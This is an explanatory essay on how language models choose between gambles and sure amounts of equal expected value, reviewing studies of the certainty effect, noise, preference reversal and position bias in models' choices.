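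The finding has held up well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the original questions. They found that 94% of the items replicated, although some effects were weaker.

The options in each of these choices have different expected values. The 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 3,200 on average, so people who took the sure 3,000 gave up 200 in expected value. In the scaled-down pair the values are 750 and 800, and in Allais's choice the gamble against the sure million is worth $1.39 million. The certainty effect shows that many people will give up expected value for a guarantee. A model that maximises expected value and uses certainty only to break ties would take the higher-valued gamble every time, so it would not show the certainty effect.

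It's also unclear how much of the effect depends on complete certainty. Diecidue and colleagues point out that in most theories the special appeal of safe options fades gradually, so a nearly safe gamble is treated almost like a safe one. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, gives an example in which the probabilities are reduced much more. Someone who prefers a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000 might also prefer a one-in-a-million chance of $300,000 to a two-in-a-million chance of $100,000. The difference between one and two chances in a million seems negligible, which might explain the switch just as well as a preference for certainty does.

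### Why noisy choices can imitate the effect

*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) reports that 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with the effect of scaling down both chances, but that the usual test is biased against expected utility when choices vary randomly. Earlier work discussed in the paper compared people's valuations instead, and found little sign of the effect overall and large differences between individuals.

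The bias appears in the temperature formula, where the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two scores. Suppose a person's scores are expected utilities, and the person takes the sure 3,000 in 80% of repeated choices. Dividing both options' chances of winning by four also divides the difference in scores by four, so the person would take the 25% chance of 3,000 only 59% of the time. This drop looks like a certainty effect, although the underlying preferences obey the independence axiom.

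Noise of this kind can move a single chooser's rate towards 50% but not past it. Kahneman and Tversky's figure fell to 35%, but it is an average over people with different preferences, and such an average can cross 50% even if no individual's rate does. Repeated answers from one chooser are better evidence, and they are easy to collect from a language model.

The problem is worse when expected values are equal. A model that breaks ties by choosing the certain option should pick each option half the time once neither is guaranteed, but noise also pushes other models toward 50%. For example, a slightly risk-averse model might pick a sure 50 over a coin flip for 100 in 92% of its replies. Halving both chances of winning also halves the difference in the options' scores, so the model would then pick a 50% chance of 50 over a 25% chance of 100 about 78% of the time. A researcher could easily mistake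 that drop for a partial preference for certainty.

### Independence tests on language models

Early results on language models don't agree. *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* gave the Allais choices to a version of GPT-3.5, which violated the independence axiom in the opposite direction to people. *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* found that GPT-4 avoided both the original paradox and the version with scaled-down chances. A model that maximises expected value would give consistent answers, but because these choices aren't ties, it could do so with any tie-breaking rule.

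In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the independence axiom on more models by comparing choices between two lotteries before and after mixing both with the same third lottery. They prompted the models to maximise monetary gain. In their example, one option is plainly better, because it offers a 67% chance of $30 while the other offers a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. A separate set of choices between sure amounts and gambles used expected values 5% to 15% apart, so it did not test exactly equal expected values.

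The test of the continuity axiom did include a tie. The model chose between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. At 50%, the two options have the same expected value. But the test only checks that the model switches once, and a model can do that whether it takes the sure $20, takes the gamble or answers "Indifferent" at the tie.

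Buchanan and Foster report that their models did worst on the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the axiom that adding a third option shouldn't change how a chooser ranks the other two. Unlike the similarly named independence axiom, it has nothing to do with mixing lotteries. To measure attitudes to risk, they assume that an option's value is its average payoff minus a penalty for its riskiness, with no separate term for certainty.

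### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A 2026 experiment comes closer to the question because it used 28 pairs of bets with no certain option. In each pair, one bet offered a likely but small prize and the other an unlikely but larger one. The expected values were nearly equal in some pairs, and in others one bet's was modestly higher.

The experiment adapted a design that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used on people in the 1970s. The model chose between the two bets in some conversations and named a selling price for each bet in others. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people often choose the bet more likely to win but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize, a pattern known as *preference reversal*.

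The four models were Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each model answered at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, in three prompt formats, ten times per question. The formats gave the probabilities as decimals, gave them as fractions, or described the model as owning the bets. There were 25,920 calls in total, including those for eight control pairs in which one bet was better in every respect. The display order was exactly balanced, no model refused outright, and only nine replies were unreadable.

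The main measure is the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices rank the bets differently. For example, if a model chose the likelier bet 80% of the time but priced it higher only 35% of the time, its inconsistency rate would be 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%. These are the averages for the main format, with probabilities as decimals:

| | Lowest reasoning settings | Highest reasoning settings |
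|---|---|---|
| Chose the likelier bet, priced the larger prize higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the larger prize, priced the likelier bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |

All four models were more consistent at the highest setting, with Claude improving the most and GPT-5.5 the least. The models were rarely inconsistent on the control pairs, so they could compare bets when one was obviously better.

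This result doesn't settle whether the models prefer certainty itself or less variation. They often chose the safer bet when neither bet was certain, which fits a preference for less variation, but the figures don't show how often they chose it overall. Suppose a model picks between the bets at random and prices the bet with the larger prize higher 80% of the time. Its rates would be 40%, 10% and 50%, very close to the results at the lowest settings. A model that breaks ties by certainty would also pick at random when neither bet is certain. The strong pattern could therefore come entirely from the prices.

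At the highest settings, the total of 30.7% is lower than it would be if the models picked at random in every pair. However, the averages include pairs in which one bet had a higher expected value, where a model would choose systematically however it breaks ties. The share of likelier bets in the nearly equal pairs alone would be far more informative than the pooled rates.

The prices don't fit either rule very well. A chooser that uses variance or certainty only to break ties should give two bets with equal expected values the same price, and a risk-averse chooser should put a lower price on the bet with the larger prize. Models may focus on the probabilities when asked to choose and on the size of the prize when asked for a price. If so, they may choose the likelier bet for its higher chance of winning, regardless of spread.

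### The missing test

Nobody seems to have run the separating test on language models using options with exactly equal expected values. The test would take few resources. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that researchers can generate betting problems in large numbers and check a model's answers against each other, without human feedback or correct answers.

Halving the chances would be a start, but replacing the sure 50 with a coin flip for 49 or 51 avoids the trouble with noise. The model would then choose between that flip and the coin flip for 0 or 100. The difference in variance is 2,499 instead of 2,500, so the slightly risk-averse model that took the sure 50 in 92% of its replies should take the narrow coin flip in 92% too. A model that favors an option only when it is guaranteed should drop to 50%. Some models might treat 49 or 51 as practically certain, so a coin flip for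 40 or 60 would be worth trying as well.

Another pair of options is needed to separate the effect of low variance from that of a low chance of getting nothing. When both options offer a single prize or nothing and have the same average, the one with the likelier prize always has the lower variance, so such pairs can't separate the two. An 80% chance of 50 and a coin flip for 10 or 70 both average 40. The first has the lower variance (400 against 900), but it is the only one that can leave the chooser with nothing.

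| Options with equal expected values | Lower variance | Certainty only | Lower chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 50, or 50% chance of 100 | sure 50 | sure 50 | sure 50 |
| 50% chance of 50, or 25% chance of 100 | 50% chance of 50 | either | 50% chance of 50 |
| Coin flip for 49 or 51, or for 0 or 100 | 49 or 51 | either | 49 or 51 |
| 80% chance of 50, or coin flip for 10 or 70 | 80% chance of 50 | either | 10 or 70 |

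The prompt should state each option's final probabilities directly. In a two-stage version of Kahneman and Tversky's scaled-down choice, people had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage and had to choose in advance between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000 at that stage. 78% chose the 3,000, compared with 35% in the one-stage version, although the overall chances were the same. If a prompt says "flip a coin, and if it lands heads you get 50 for certain", a model could likewise respond to the word "certain" even though the option as a whole is a gamble.

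## What models choose when expected values are equal

When a gamble and a sure amount are worth the same on average, most language models usually take the sure amount. The best evidence comes from two experiments published in late 2026. Marks and Vollberg gave nine models several hundred such choices each and counted how often they took the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues measured how large the sure amount had to be before each of nine models stopped gambling, and from that we can work out what each model did when the expected values were equal. Only Llama 4 Maverick was in both experiments, and it behaved very differently in the two.

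### Ties in a gambling task

Marks and Vollberg mainly wanted to know how models rate the feelings that go with winning and losing, but they also had the models make choices. Each choice was between a 50/50 gamble and a sure option, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. There were three kinds, in equal numbers:

- a chance to win one amount or lose another, against a guaranteed £0 (a *mixed* gamble)
- a chance to win an amount or get nothing, against a smaller guaranteed win
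- a chance to lose an amount or lose nothing, against a smaller guaranteed loss

A mixed gamble is a tie if the possible win equals the possible loss, such as a coin flip to win or lose £5. The other two kinds are ties if the sure amount is half the amount at stake, such as a guaranteed £3 against a 50% chance of £6. Ties were common because the researchers picked many sure amounts close to the gamble's expected value. In the main condition, about 570 of each model's roughly 2,700 choices were ties.

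This is how often each model took the gamble:

| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% |
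| GPT-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% |

With this many ties, a model that picked at random would usually take the gamble in 46% to 54% of them. Eight of the nine models took it less often than that, and one took it more often.

The last column means different things for different models. Llama 4 Maverick gambled least at ties, but it also turned down most gambles that were worth more than the sure option. It seems to avoid gambles in general, and none of the researchers' formulas based on money fitted its choices well. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, took more than half of the gambles that were worth less than the sure option, so its 56.6% at ties looks like a general readiness to gamble.

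The preference for the certain option is clearest in GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5. These five models took at least 94% of the gambles that were worth more than the certain option and at most 10% of those that were worth less. When the expected values were equal, they took between 14% and 38% of the gambles. They would have taken about half if they cared only about expected value and made occasional mistakes.

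Almost all of GPT-5-nano's departures from expected value occurred at ties. The formula for a chooser that considers only expected value correctly predicted 81.7% of the model's choices, which leaves about 494 wrong predictions. At every tie, the formula gives the gamble a 50% probability, which Marks and Vollberg count as predicting the gamble. GPT-5-nano took the sure option at 86% of its 571 ties, so ties account for about 491 of the wrong predictions. Outside the ties, the formula failed only about three times in more than 2,100 choices.

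### Gains, losses and mixed gambles

The published figures combine all three kinds of tie, which can hide opposite preferences for gains and losses. People often take the sure option among gains and the gamble among losses, a pattern psychologists call the *reflection effect*. A model with strong preferences of this kind would show only a moderate preference for certainty in the pooled figure.

We can estimate how many ties of each kind there were. In a second study, Marks and Vollberg used only mixed gambles, and 184 of 1,350 were ties. The first study had 900 mixed gambles per model, built in the same way, so roughly 120 of them should be ties. That leaves about 450 ties, or about 225 each for gains and losses, since the researchers built those two kinds as mirror images.

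A model that gambled at every loss tie and took the sure option at every gain or mixed tie would gamble at 225 of 572 ties, or 39%. Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 both gambled at 38.1% of ties.

That could be a coincidence, but there is a second hint in the formula that best fitted these two models, a version of prospect theory with one shared curve for gains and losses. This version always predicts opposite choices at gain ties and loss ties, and it matched 93.1% of the choices of both models. The fit alone doesn't show whether the models played safe on gains and gambled on losses, because the reverse pattern could produce the same numbers.

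GPT-5-nano can't be following this pattern strictly, because it took the gamble at only about 80 ties in total. Even if all 80 were loss ties, it must have taken the sure loss at around 145 others. Its preference for certainty therefore probably extends to losses.

An older test did separate gains from losses. In *Evaluating Risk Preferences in GPT Models*, Chen, Domingo and Hayes gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o only choices between options with equal expected values. One choice was between a sure loss of $10 and a 10% chance of losing $100. They combined 20 sure amounts, from a loss of $10 to a gain of $10, with 19 probabilities, from 5% to 95%, to make 380 problems. They gave the models each problem 50 times in each of three wordings.

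GPT-4o strongly preferred the sure option for gains in two of the three wordings and gambled more often for losses, as people do. In all three wordings, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured whichever option was labelled J. Both models are long out of date, but GPT-4o's results make the human-like pattern the more likely one for Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5. Marks and Vollberg have published those two models' individual choices, so anyone could check this directly.

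### Ties in stock trading

The second study by Marks and Vollberg replaced the abstract gambles with a trading app. News due tomorrow would move a stock's price up by one percentage or down by another, with equal probability, and the model had to decide whether to buy. Not buying meant a certain change of 0%. A choice was a tie if the possible rise and fall were the same size.

Only GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 took part, each under three conditions. In one condition, each choice came in a separate prompt. In another, the prompt also contained the model's earlier ratings of how price changes would feel. In the last, a single prompt listed all the choices. The figures are the share of 184 ties at which the model bought the stock:

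| | Separate prompts | With earlier ratings | One list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32.6% | 0% |

In separate prompts, GPT-5-nano bought every stock with a positive expected change and rejected every stock with a negative one. It also rejected all 184 stocks with an expected change of zero. All 1,350 choices are what a model would make if it used a preference for certainty only to break ties.

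A preference for certainty is only one possible explanation. In every tie, the stock could go down as well as up, so a model that gave losses more weight than gains would also reject all of them. Marks and Vollberg point out that any extra weight, however small, is enough. Not buying is also both the certain option and the option of doing nothing, so a model that avoids acting without a reason would make the same choices. Two of the three kinds of choice in the earlier gambling task avoid this second problem, because the sure option was a guaranteed win or loss. In the third kind, the mixed gambles, the sure option was a guaranteed £0, which left things as they were.

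GPT-5-nano was less consistent in the gambling task. When it saw all the gambles in one list, it took 44% of those with the same expected value as the sure option, compared with 14% when it saw each one separately. It still took 99% of the gambles worth more than the sure option and almost none of those worth less. The list format removed most of its preference for the sure option at ties, but had no such effect in the stock task. How a model breaks ties can apparently depend on details that make little difference when one option is better.

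### What a switching point of 9.5 tokens means

Mikaelson and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They showed each choice in a separate conversation, with the sure option first in half of them. They report switching points instead of the share of sure choices at each amount, so readers have to infer what the models chose when expected values were equal.

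GPT-5.6 Sol had a certainty equivalent of 9.5 tokens in the token game. A model gets this result if it chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10. If it had chosen at random when the expected values were equal, its certainty equivalent would have been 10, so the whole difference comes from that one choice.

The switch must also have been sharp, because the interval around the estimate covers nearly the whole gap between 9 and 10. This happens when the model always chooses the gamble over a sure 9 and always chooses a sure 10 over the gamble. Mixed replies at both amounts would have produced a narrower interval. GLM-5.2 also has a certainty equivalent of 9.5, but its interval is only 9.35 to 9.65, so its replies must have varied around the switch.

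Mikaelson and colleagues describe GPT-5.6's average switching point of 9.49 tokens as "perfect risk neutrality". But by their own definition, a risk-neutral chooser is indifferent when the sure amount equals the gamble's expected value, and GPT-5.6 takes the sure amount there. By the same convention, they call the smaller GPT-4.1 mini risk seeking, although it switched at 10.02 tokens on average, almost exactly the expected value, which makes it close to indifferent.

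### Bare gambles and the value 0.475

In another experiment, which they call the anchor study, Mikaelson and colleagues removed all context and offered plain 50/50 gambles in dollars. The 16 gambles combined four average payoffs ($4, $20, $100 and $200) with four standard deviations (15%, 40%, 70% and 100% of the average). The results served as a baseline for judging how much a story about pensions or medicine changes a model's choices.

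To compare such different gambles, they put every certainty equivalent on a scale from 0 to 1:

u = (certainty equivalent − low outcome) / (high outcome − low outcome)

A score of 0.5 means the certainty equivalent equals the expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 0.475 on the widest gambles and 0.479 on the narrowest, whether the average was $4 or $200. Mikaelson and colleagues include both among five models that are "mildly risk averse to a bare gamble".

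However, 0.475 and 9.5 tokens are the same result, since a certainty equivalent of 9.5 on a gamble between 0 and 20 tokens gives 9.5 / 20 = 0.475. The same behaviour therefore counts as perfect risk neutrality in one experiment and mild risk aversion in the other.

We need to know the distance between the sure amounts to be sure that the anchor value comes from the tie. The researchers don't state it, but they report that both models switched at the first sure amount below the expected value. If the models took the sure option at the tie and gambled one step below it, the crossing point is half a step below 0.5. Half a step is then 0.025, so a full step is 0.05, or 5% of the distance between the gamble's outcomes.

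The widest gamble with an average of $200 pays either $0 or $400, so each step in the sure amount is $20. The models chose a sure $200 over the gamble but chose the gamble over a sure $180, so their certainty equivalent is taken as the midpoint, $190. Dividing 190 by 400 gives 0.475.

The narrowest gamble with the same average pays $170 or $230. Its score is 0.021 below 0.5, which is half a step, so a full step is about 4.2% of the $60 range, or $2.50. The models switched between $197.50 and $200, and the midpoint of $198.75 gives the reported score of (198.75 − 170) / 60 = 0.479.

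Another possible reading is that the models also took the sure amount one step below the expected value and gambled only at the next step down. The steps on the widest gamble would then be $6.67, which is a strange size to choose. The token game also supports the first reading, because its step size is known and the same two models got the equivalent of 0.475 there.

The "mild risk aversion" of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash on these gambles may therefore only reflect how they choose when expected values are equal. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 are clearly more risk-averse. On the widest $200 gamble, Sonnet switched at about $172, Opus at $165 and GLM at only $65. DeepSeek V4 Pro is in between at about $185, which is consistent with taking the sure $200 and occasionally the sure $180.

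Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, took the sure amount at every step on the widest gambles, even when that amount was $0. A coin flip for $0 or a positive amount can't do worse than a sure $0, so this looks like a failure to understand the task. Mikaelson and colleagues didn't calculate a baseline for the model.

### How large a premium could go unnoticed

A model with a small but real risk premium could get the same half-step result. If it chooses the gamble when the certain option is one step below the expected value, we know only that its premium is less than one step.

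A small step doesn't automatically make for a sensitive test, because some of the gambles with small steps also involve little risk. For a slightly risk-averse chooser, the premium is roughly proportional to the variance. We can use this to convert each limit into the premium that the same chooser would pay to avoid a gamble between nothing and double the average:

| Experiment | Gamble's outcomes | Step, as a share of expected value | Same risk aversion on a gamble for nothing or double |
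|---|---|---|---|
| Token game | nothing or double | 10% | 10% |
| Dollar amounts from $10 to $10 million | 50% below or above the average | 2.5% | 10% |
| Bare gambles, widest | nothing or double | 10% | 10% |
| Bare gambles, narrowest | 15% below or above the average | 1.25% | 56% |

The narrowest gambles have the smallest steps but are by far the weakest test, because their variance is only 2.25% of that of the widest gambles. A chooser that would pay a premium of 9% on the widest gamble would pay about 0.2% on the narrowest, far too little to show up. The gamble with finer dollar steps has a quarter of the variance, which likewise cancels the benefit of the smaller steps.

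The range of amounts in the bare gambles sets a tighter limit for a chooser with the utility function from earlier, u(x) = x − ex², because its premium rises much faster than the amounts at stake. If this chooser takes a gamble averaging $200 over a sure $180, e can be at most about 0.0004. Its premium on the coin flip for 20 tokens would then be only about 0.04 tokens, assuming it treats a token like a dollar. That assumption is reasonable for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave consistent results in dollars and tokens. The limit doesn't apply to a chooser whose premium is a fixed percentage of the expected value. That premium could still be as high as 10% on the widest gambles.

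The experiment with amounts from $10 to $10 million partly tests whether models prefer the certain option only as a tie-breaker. GPT-5.6 Sol had a premium of about zero when the average was $10, which is consistent with a pure tie-breaker, although it became more cautious as the amounts grew. Gemini 3.8 Flash already had a premium of about 5% at $10, which is too large for a tie-breaker alone to explain, given steps of 2.5%. The evidence that only the tie matters is therefore stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, the prompts in this experiment were different, because they asked the model to explain its reasoning before accepting or rejecting the sure amount.

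### Choosing for a person or another AI

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the tokens. The model chose for itself, for a human or for another language model. In the last two cases it had to estimate what the recipient would prefer. These are the certainty equivalents in tokens, for the same coin flip between 20 and nothing:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
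|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

A value below 10 generally means that the model chose the sure option more often than not when the expected values were equal. Of the 27 values, 26 are below 10.

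For every recipient, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the sure option when it matched the gamble's expected value. They took a sure 10 tokens but chose the gamble over a sure 9, so the game provides no evidence that they would accept a lower expected value for certainty. The researchers also ran versions in which the tokens would determine how many processor cores an AI received, how strongly its future replies were steered towards being helpful, or how much money a person got, at $10 per token. GPT-5.6 Sol's switching point was 9.5 in all of them. Sonnet 5's moved by about a quarter of a token when a person's tokens were worth money.

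When choosing for a person, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 accepted a lower expected value in return for certainty. Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 7.98 tokens for a gamble with an expected value of 10, which means it took a sure 8 tokens about half the time and a sure 9 more often. Its risk premium was about 2 tokens, or a fifth of the expected value. The premium was 2.24 tokens for Kimi K3 and about 1.7 for GLM-5.2. A tie-breaking rule can't explain these choices, because it applies only when expected values are equal.

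These premiums may reflect the models' beliefs about people more than their own attitude to risk. The prompt asked them to estimate the person's preferences, and people usually dislike such gambles. A model that maximizes expected value when choosing for itself could still take a sure 8 for someone it believed would prefer it. Kimi K3 fits this description well, since it switched at 9.6 when choosing for itself. Opus 5 fits it less well. Its value when choosing for itself was 9.10, with an interval from 8.96 to 9.20, which means it sometimes took a sure 9 when nobody else was affected.

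Llama 4 Maverick is the exception, because when it chose for itself, it took the gamble over a sure 10 and switched to the sure option at 11. Its certainty equivalent was 10.44 (interval 10.01 to 10.57). These choices are still close to those of an expected-value maximiser that breaks ties in favour of the gamble. When it chose for a person, it took the sure option at the tie, like most of the other models.

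This is hard to reconcile with Marks and Vollberg's results, in which the same model took the gamble in only 10.8% of ties and turned down most gambles that were worth more. The two tasks differed in currency, amounts, temperature and other respects. Currency probably explains part of the gap, because Llama 4 Maverick was also more cautious with dollars than with tokens when Mikaelson and colleagues compared the two directly. On the widest $200 gamble, it switched at about $123. For this model at least, the preference at ties in one experiment doesn't reliably predict the preference in another.

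Even the models that switched between options right where expected values were equal in bare gambles didn't always do so in realistic scenarios. In one scenario, a model managing a pension fund for teachers must choose between a fund with a certain return and one that is equally likely to return 12% or 2% a year for a decade, an average of 7%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash followed expected value closely in the other scenarios but were strongly risk-averse in this one. In a published reply, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a certain 5.5%.

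The scenario also shows that a tie can depend on what is averaged. A certain 7% matches the gamble's average annual return. But after ten years, £1 invested at 7% grows to about £1.97, while the gamble leaves an average of £2.16, because the good outcome compounds. The certain return would have to be about 8% to match the gamble's expected final wealth. A model that took the certain 7% might be breaking a tie between annual returns, or giving up almost a tenth of the expected final wealth.

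## Order, labels and wording as rival tie-breakers

A model that takes a sure 10 tokens over a coin flip for 20 may be choosing the sure option because it comes first in the prompt, is labelled A, or has simpler wording, rather than because it is certain. Features like these can influence any choice, but a large difference in expected value usually outweighs them. When the expected values are equal, even a weak influence can decide the answer.

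### Why a small bias matters at a tie

The temperature formula given earlier is called *softmax*. Dividing its top and bottom by exp(u(A)/T) gives

probability of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

where g is the gap between the two scores, u(A) − u(B), and T is the temperature. Only the gap counts, so scores of 3 and 2 lead to the same choices as scores of 103 and 102. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 0 gives a 50% probability of A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%.

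Adding the same amount to an option's score changes its probability much more when the two options' scores are nearly equal. An extra half point raises A's probability from 50% to 62% if the scores were tied, but only from 99.75% to 99.85% if A was already 6 points ahead.

Suppose a model is indifferent between the sure option and the gamble, but whichever option comes first gets one extra point in its score. The model takes the sure option 73% of the time when it comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. A researcher who always put it first would see what looks like a clear preference for certainty. A low temperature widens the gap between these percentages, as it magnifies the effect of any small difference in scores.

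Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax is equivalent to the *random utility model*, which economists have used since the 1970s to analyse people's choices. In that model, a chooser adds a random error to each option's utility and takes the option with the highest total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, and the temperature sets their size, the choice probabilities are exactly those of softmax.

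Despite the equivalence, an option's score can reflect a bonus for being labeled A as well as how much the model values the option.

### Choosing between identical portfolios

To measure that bonus, Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models choices between a portfolio and an exact copy of it. They used 170 portfolios, with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. A model that ignored position and labels would have chosen option A half the time.

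Only two models came close to splitting the probability evenly between the two letters in each pair. Llama 3.1 8B gave the more popular letter an average of 58%, and Gemma 2 9B gave it 60%. The average was 87% for Llama 3.1 70B and at least 95% for the other nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Among the seven open models, all but Gemma 4 tended to favour the first option.

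It doesn't matter to a user which of two identical portfolios a model picks. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models gave it the higher probability. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of options is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences isn't, and that this instability only becomes visible when the model is nearly indifferent between the options.

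The test for position effects showed the seven open models each pair of portfolios twice, with the order swapped. If a model picks the same position both times, position has decided the choice. This happens whenever the score bonus for position is larger than the score gap between the portfolios themselves.

| Type of choice | Average gap from the portfolios | Same position picked in both orders |
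|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and a lower risk | 6.1 | 0% |
| One has a higher return, the other a lower risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Equally good according to the estimated utility function | 1.8 | 42% |

The first figure is zero out of 1,260 pairs. For equally good portfolios, individual models ranged from 27% (Gemma 2) to 59% (Llama 3.1 70B).

### Risk against position at an exact tie

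The riskier of two equally good portfolios had a higher expected return to make up for its risk, because all twelve models were risk-averse. Buchanan and Foster value portfolios with the same formula as the slightly risk-averse chooser described earlier, μ − e(σ² + μ²), but write β instead of e. Their estimates of β, which rises with risk aversion, range from about 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. To switch from a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 10% to one with a standard deviation of 20%, Qwen would need about 1 percentage point of extra return and Ministral about 4.8. Both would therefore give up expected value to reduce risk, which a tie-breaking rule can't explain.

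We can also use these estimates to predict the gap in scores at an exact tie, where the two portfolios' values differ only by β times the difference in variance. A second estimated number, κ, converts value into score. With standard deviations of 10% and 20%, the variances are 100 and 400, so the safer portfolio should score higher by κ × β × 300.

| Model | Advantage of the safer portfolio | Average bonus for position |
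|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.99 | 0.57 (second option) |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.63 | 1.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.17 |

In six of the seven models, position should outweigh risk, even though all seven are risk-averse. If the riskier portfolio had a standard deviation of 40% instead, the safer one's advantage would be five times as large and would outweigh position in every model. Position bias is therefore less likely to decide a tie when the riskier option's outcomes vary more.

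The bonuses in the table are averages over many choices, and they may be too low for ties. Qwen3 8B's average bonus is 0.30, but its 99% preference for one of two identical portfolios requires a gap of about 5. Five of the other six models also had a larger gap between identical portfolios than their average bonus suggests. Position seems to matter more when the options are more alike, so a correction based on ordinary choices could be much too small at a tie.

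### When "A" means "no preference"

*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values implied by models' choices, suggests that position matters more between similar options because models use it to choose when they have no preference but must pick a letter. In one comparison involving money, GPT-4o picked A in both orders. When the researchers raised the amount, it picked the money every time. So the amount did affect its choice, but at the original amount it had no preference strong enough to outweigh position.

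On this interpretation, a model that answers "A" in both orders should count as indifferent between the two options. Averaging over the orders treats it that way, because each option is chosen once. *Utility Engineering* found that the averaged answers fitted a consistent set of preferences much better than answers from a single order.

The same link between uncertainty and order appears in questions that have correct answers. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, reordering the options changed answers more often when models were less accurate and less certain.

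In a small pilot, caprica.blog's *It's not what you said, it's how you said it* gave Llama 3.2 3B a choice between a sure amount, ranging from $1,000 to $1 billion, and a 50% chance of double that amount. The prompt said that the expected values were equal. Across 100 runs per version, the model strongly preferred whichever option came first. Explaining the experiment shifted its choices but didn't remove the effect. Telling it to read both options carefully reduced the effect. The pilot tested one very small, old model, so it tells us little about current ones.

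Models can also have arbitrary preferences unrelated to position. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, such as the faces of a die or interchangeable everyday items. They asked each question 50 times at a temperature of 1 and allowed no written reasoning. In the English text questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose its favourite option on average 57 percentage points more often than chance, and Kimi K2.5 chose its favourite 25 points more often. The favourites persisted when the researchers changed the labels. This supports the earlier point that an indifferent model need not split its answers evenly.

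### Swapping the order in newer models

Position bias can't explain most of the results from Marks and Vollberg. They balanced the order of the options, so a model that always picked A would have taken the gamble in about half of the ties. Eight of their nine models took it much less often. Only GPT-4o-mini took it close to half the time, so position bias could explain many of its answers.

Balancing the order of the options stops position from creating a false preference, but position can still hide the strength of a real one. Suppose a model favours the sure option by 2.9 points on a log-odds scale and whichever option comes first by 3. It takes the sure option almost every time when it comes first and about 48% of the time when it comes second, or 74% overall. A model that favours the sure option by only 1 point and ignores position gets nearly the same result, 73%.

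Mikaelson and colleagues report the effect of order separately. In their token game, a model that broke ties by position would take a sure 10 tokens when the sure option came first and the gamble when the gamble came first. Its switching point would be 9.5 tokens in one order and 10.5 in the other, a difference of one token. They also tried 37 rewordings of the prompt and 30 versions with an extra sentence. These are the largest differences in switching point, in tokens:

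| Change | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewordings | 0.860 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Extra sentences | 0.907 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Sure amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format of the reply | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0 | 0.022 |

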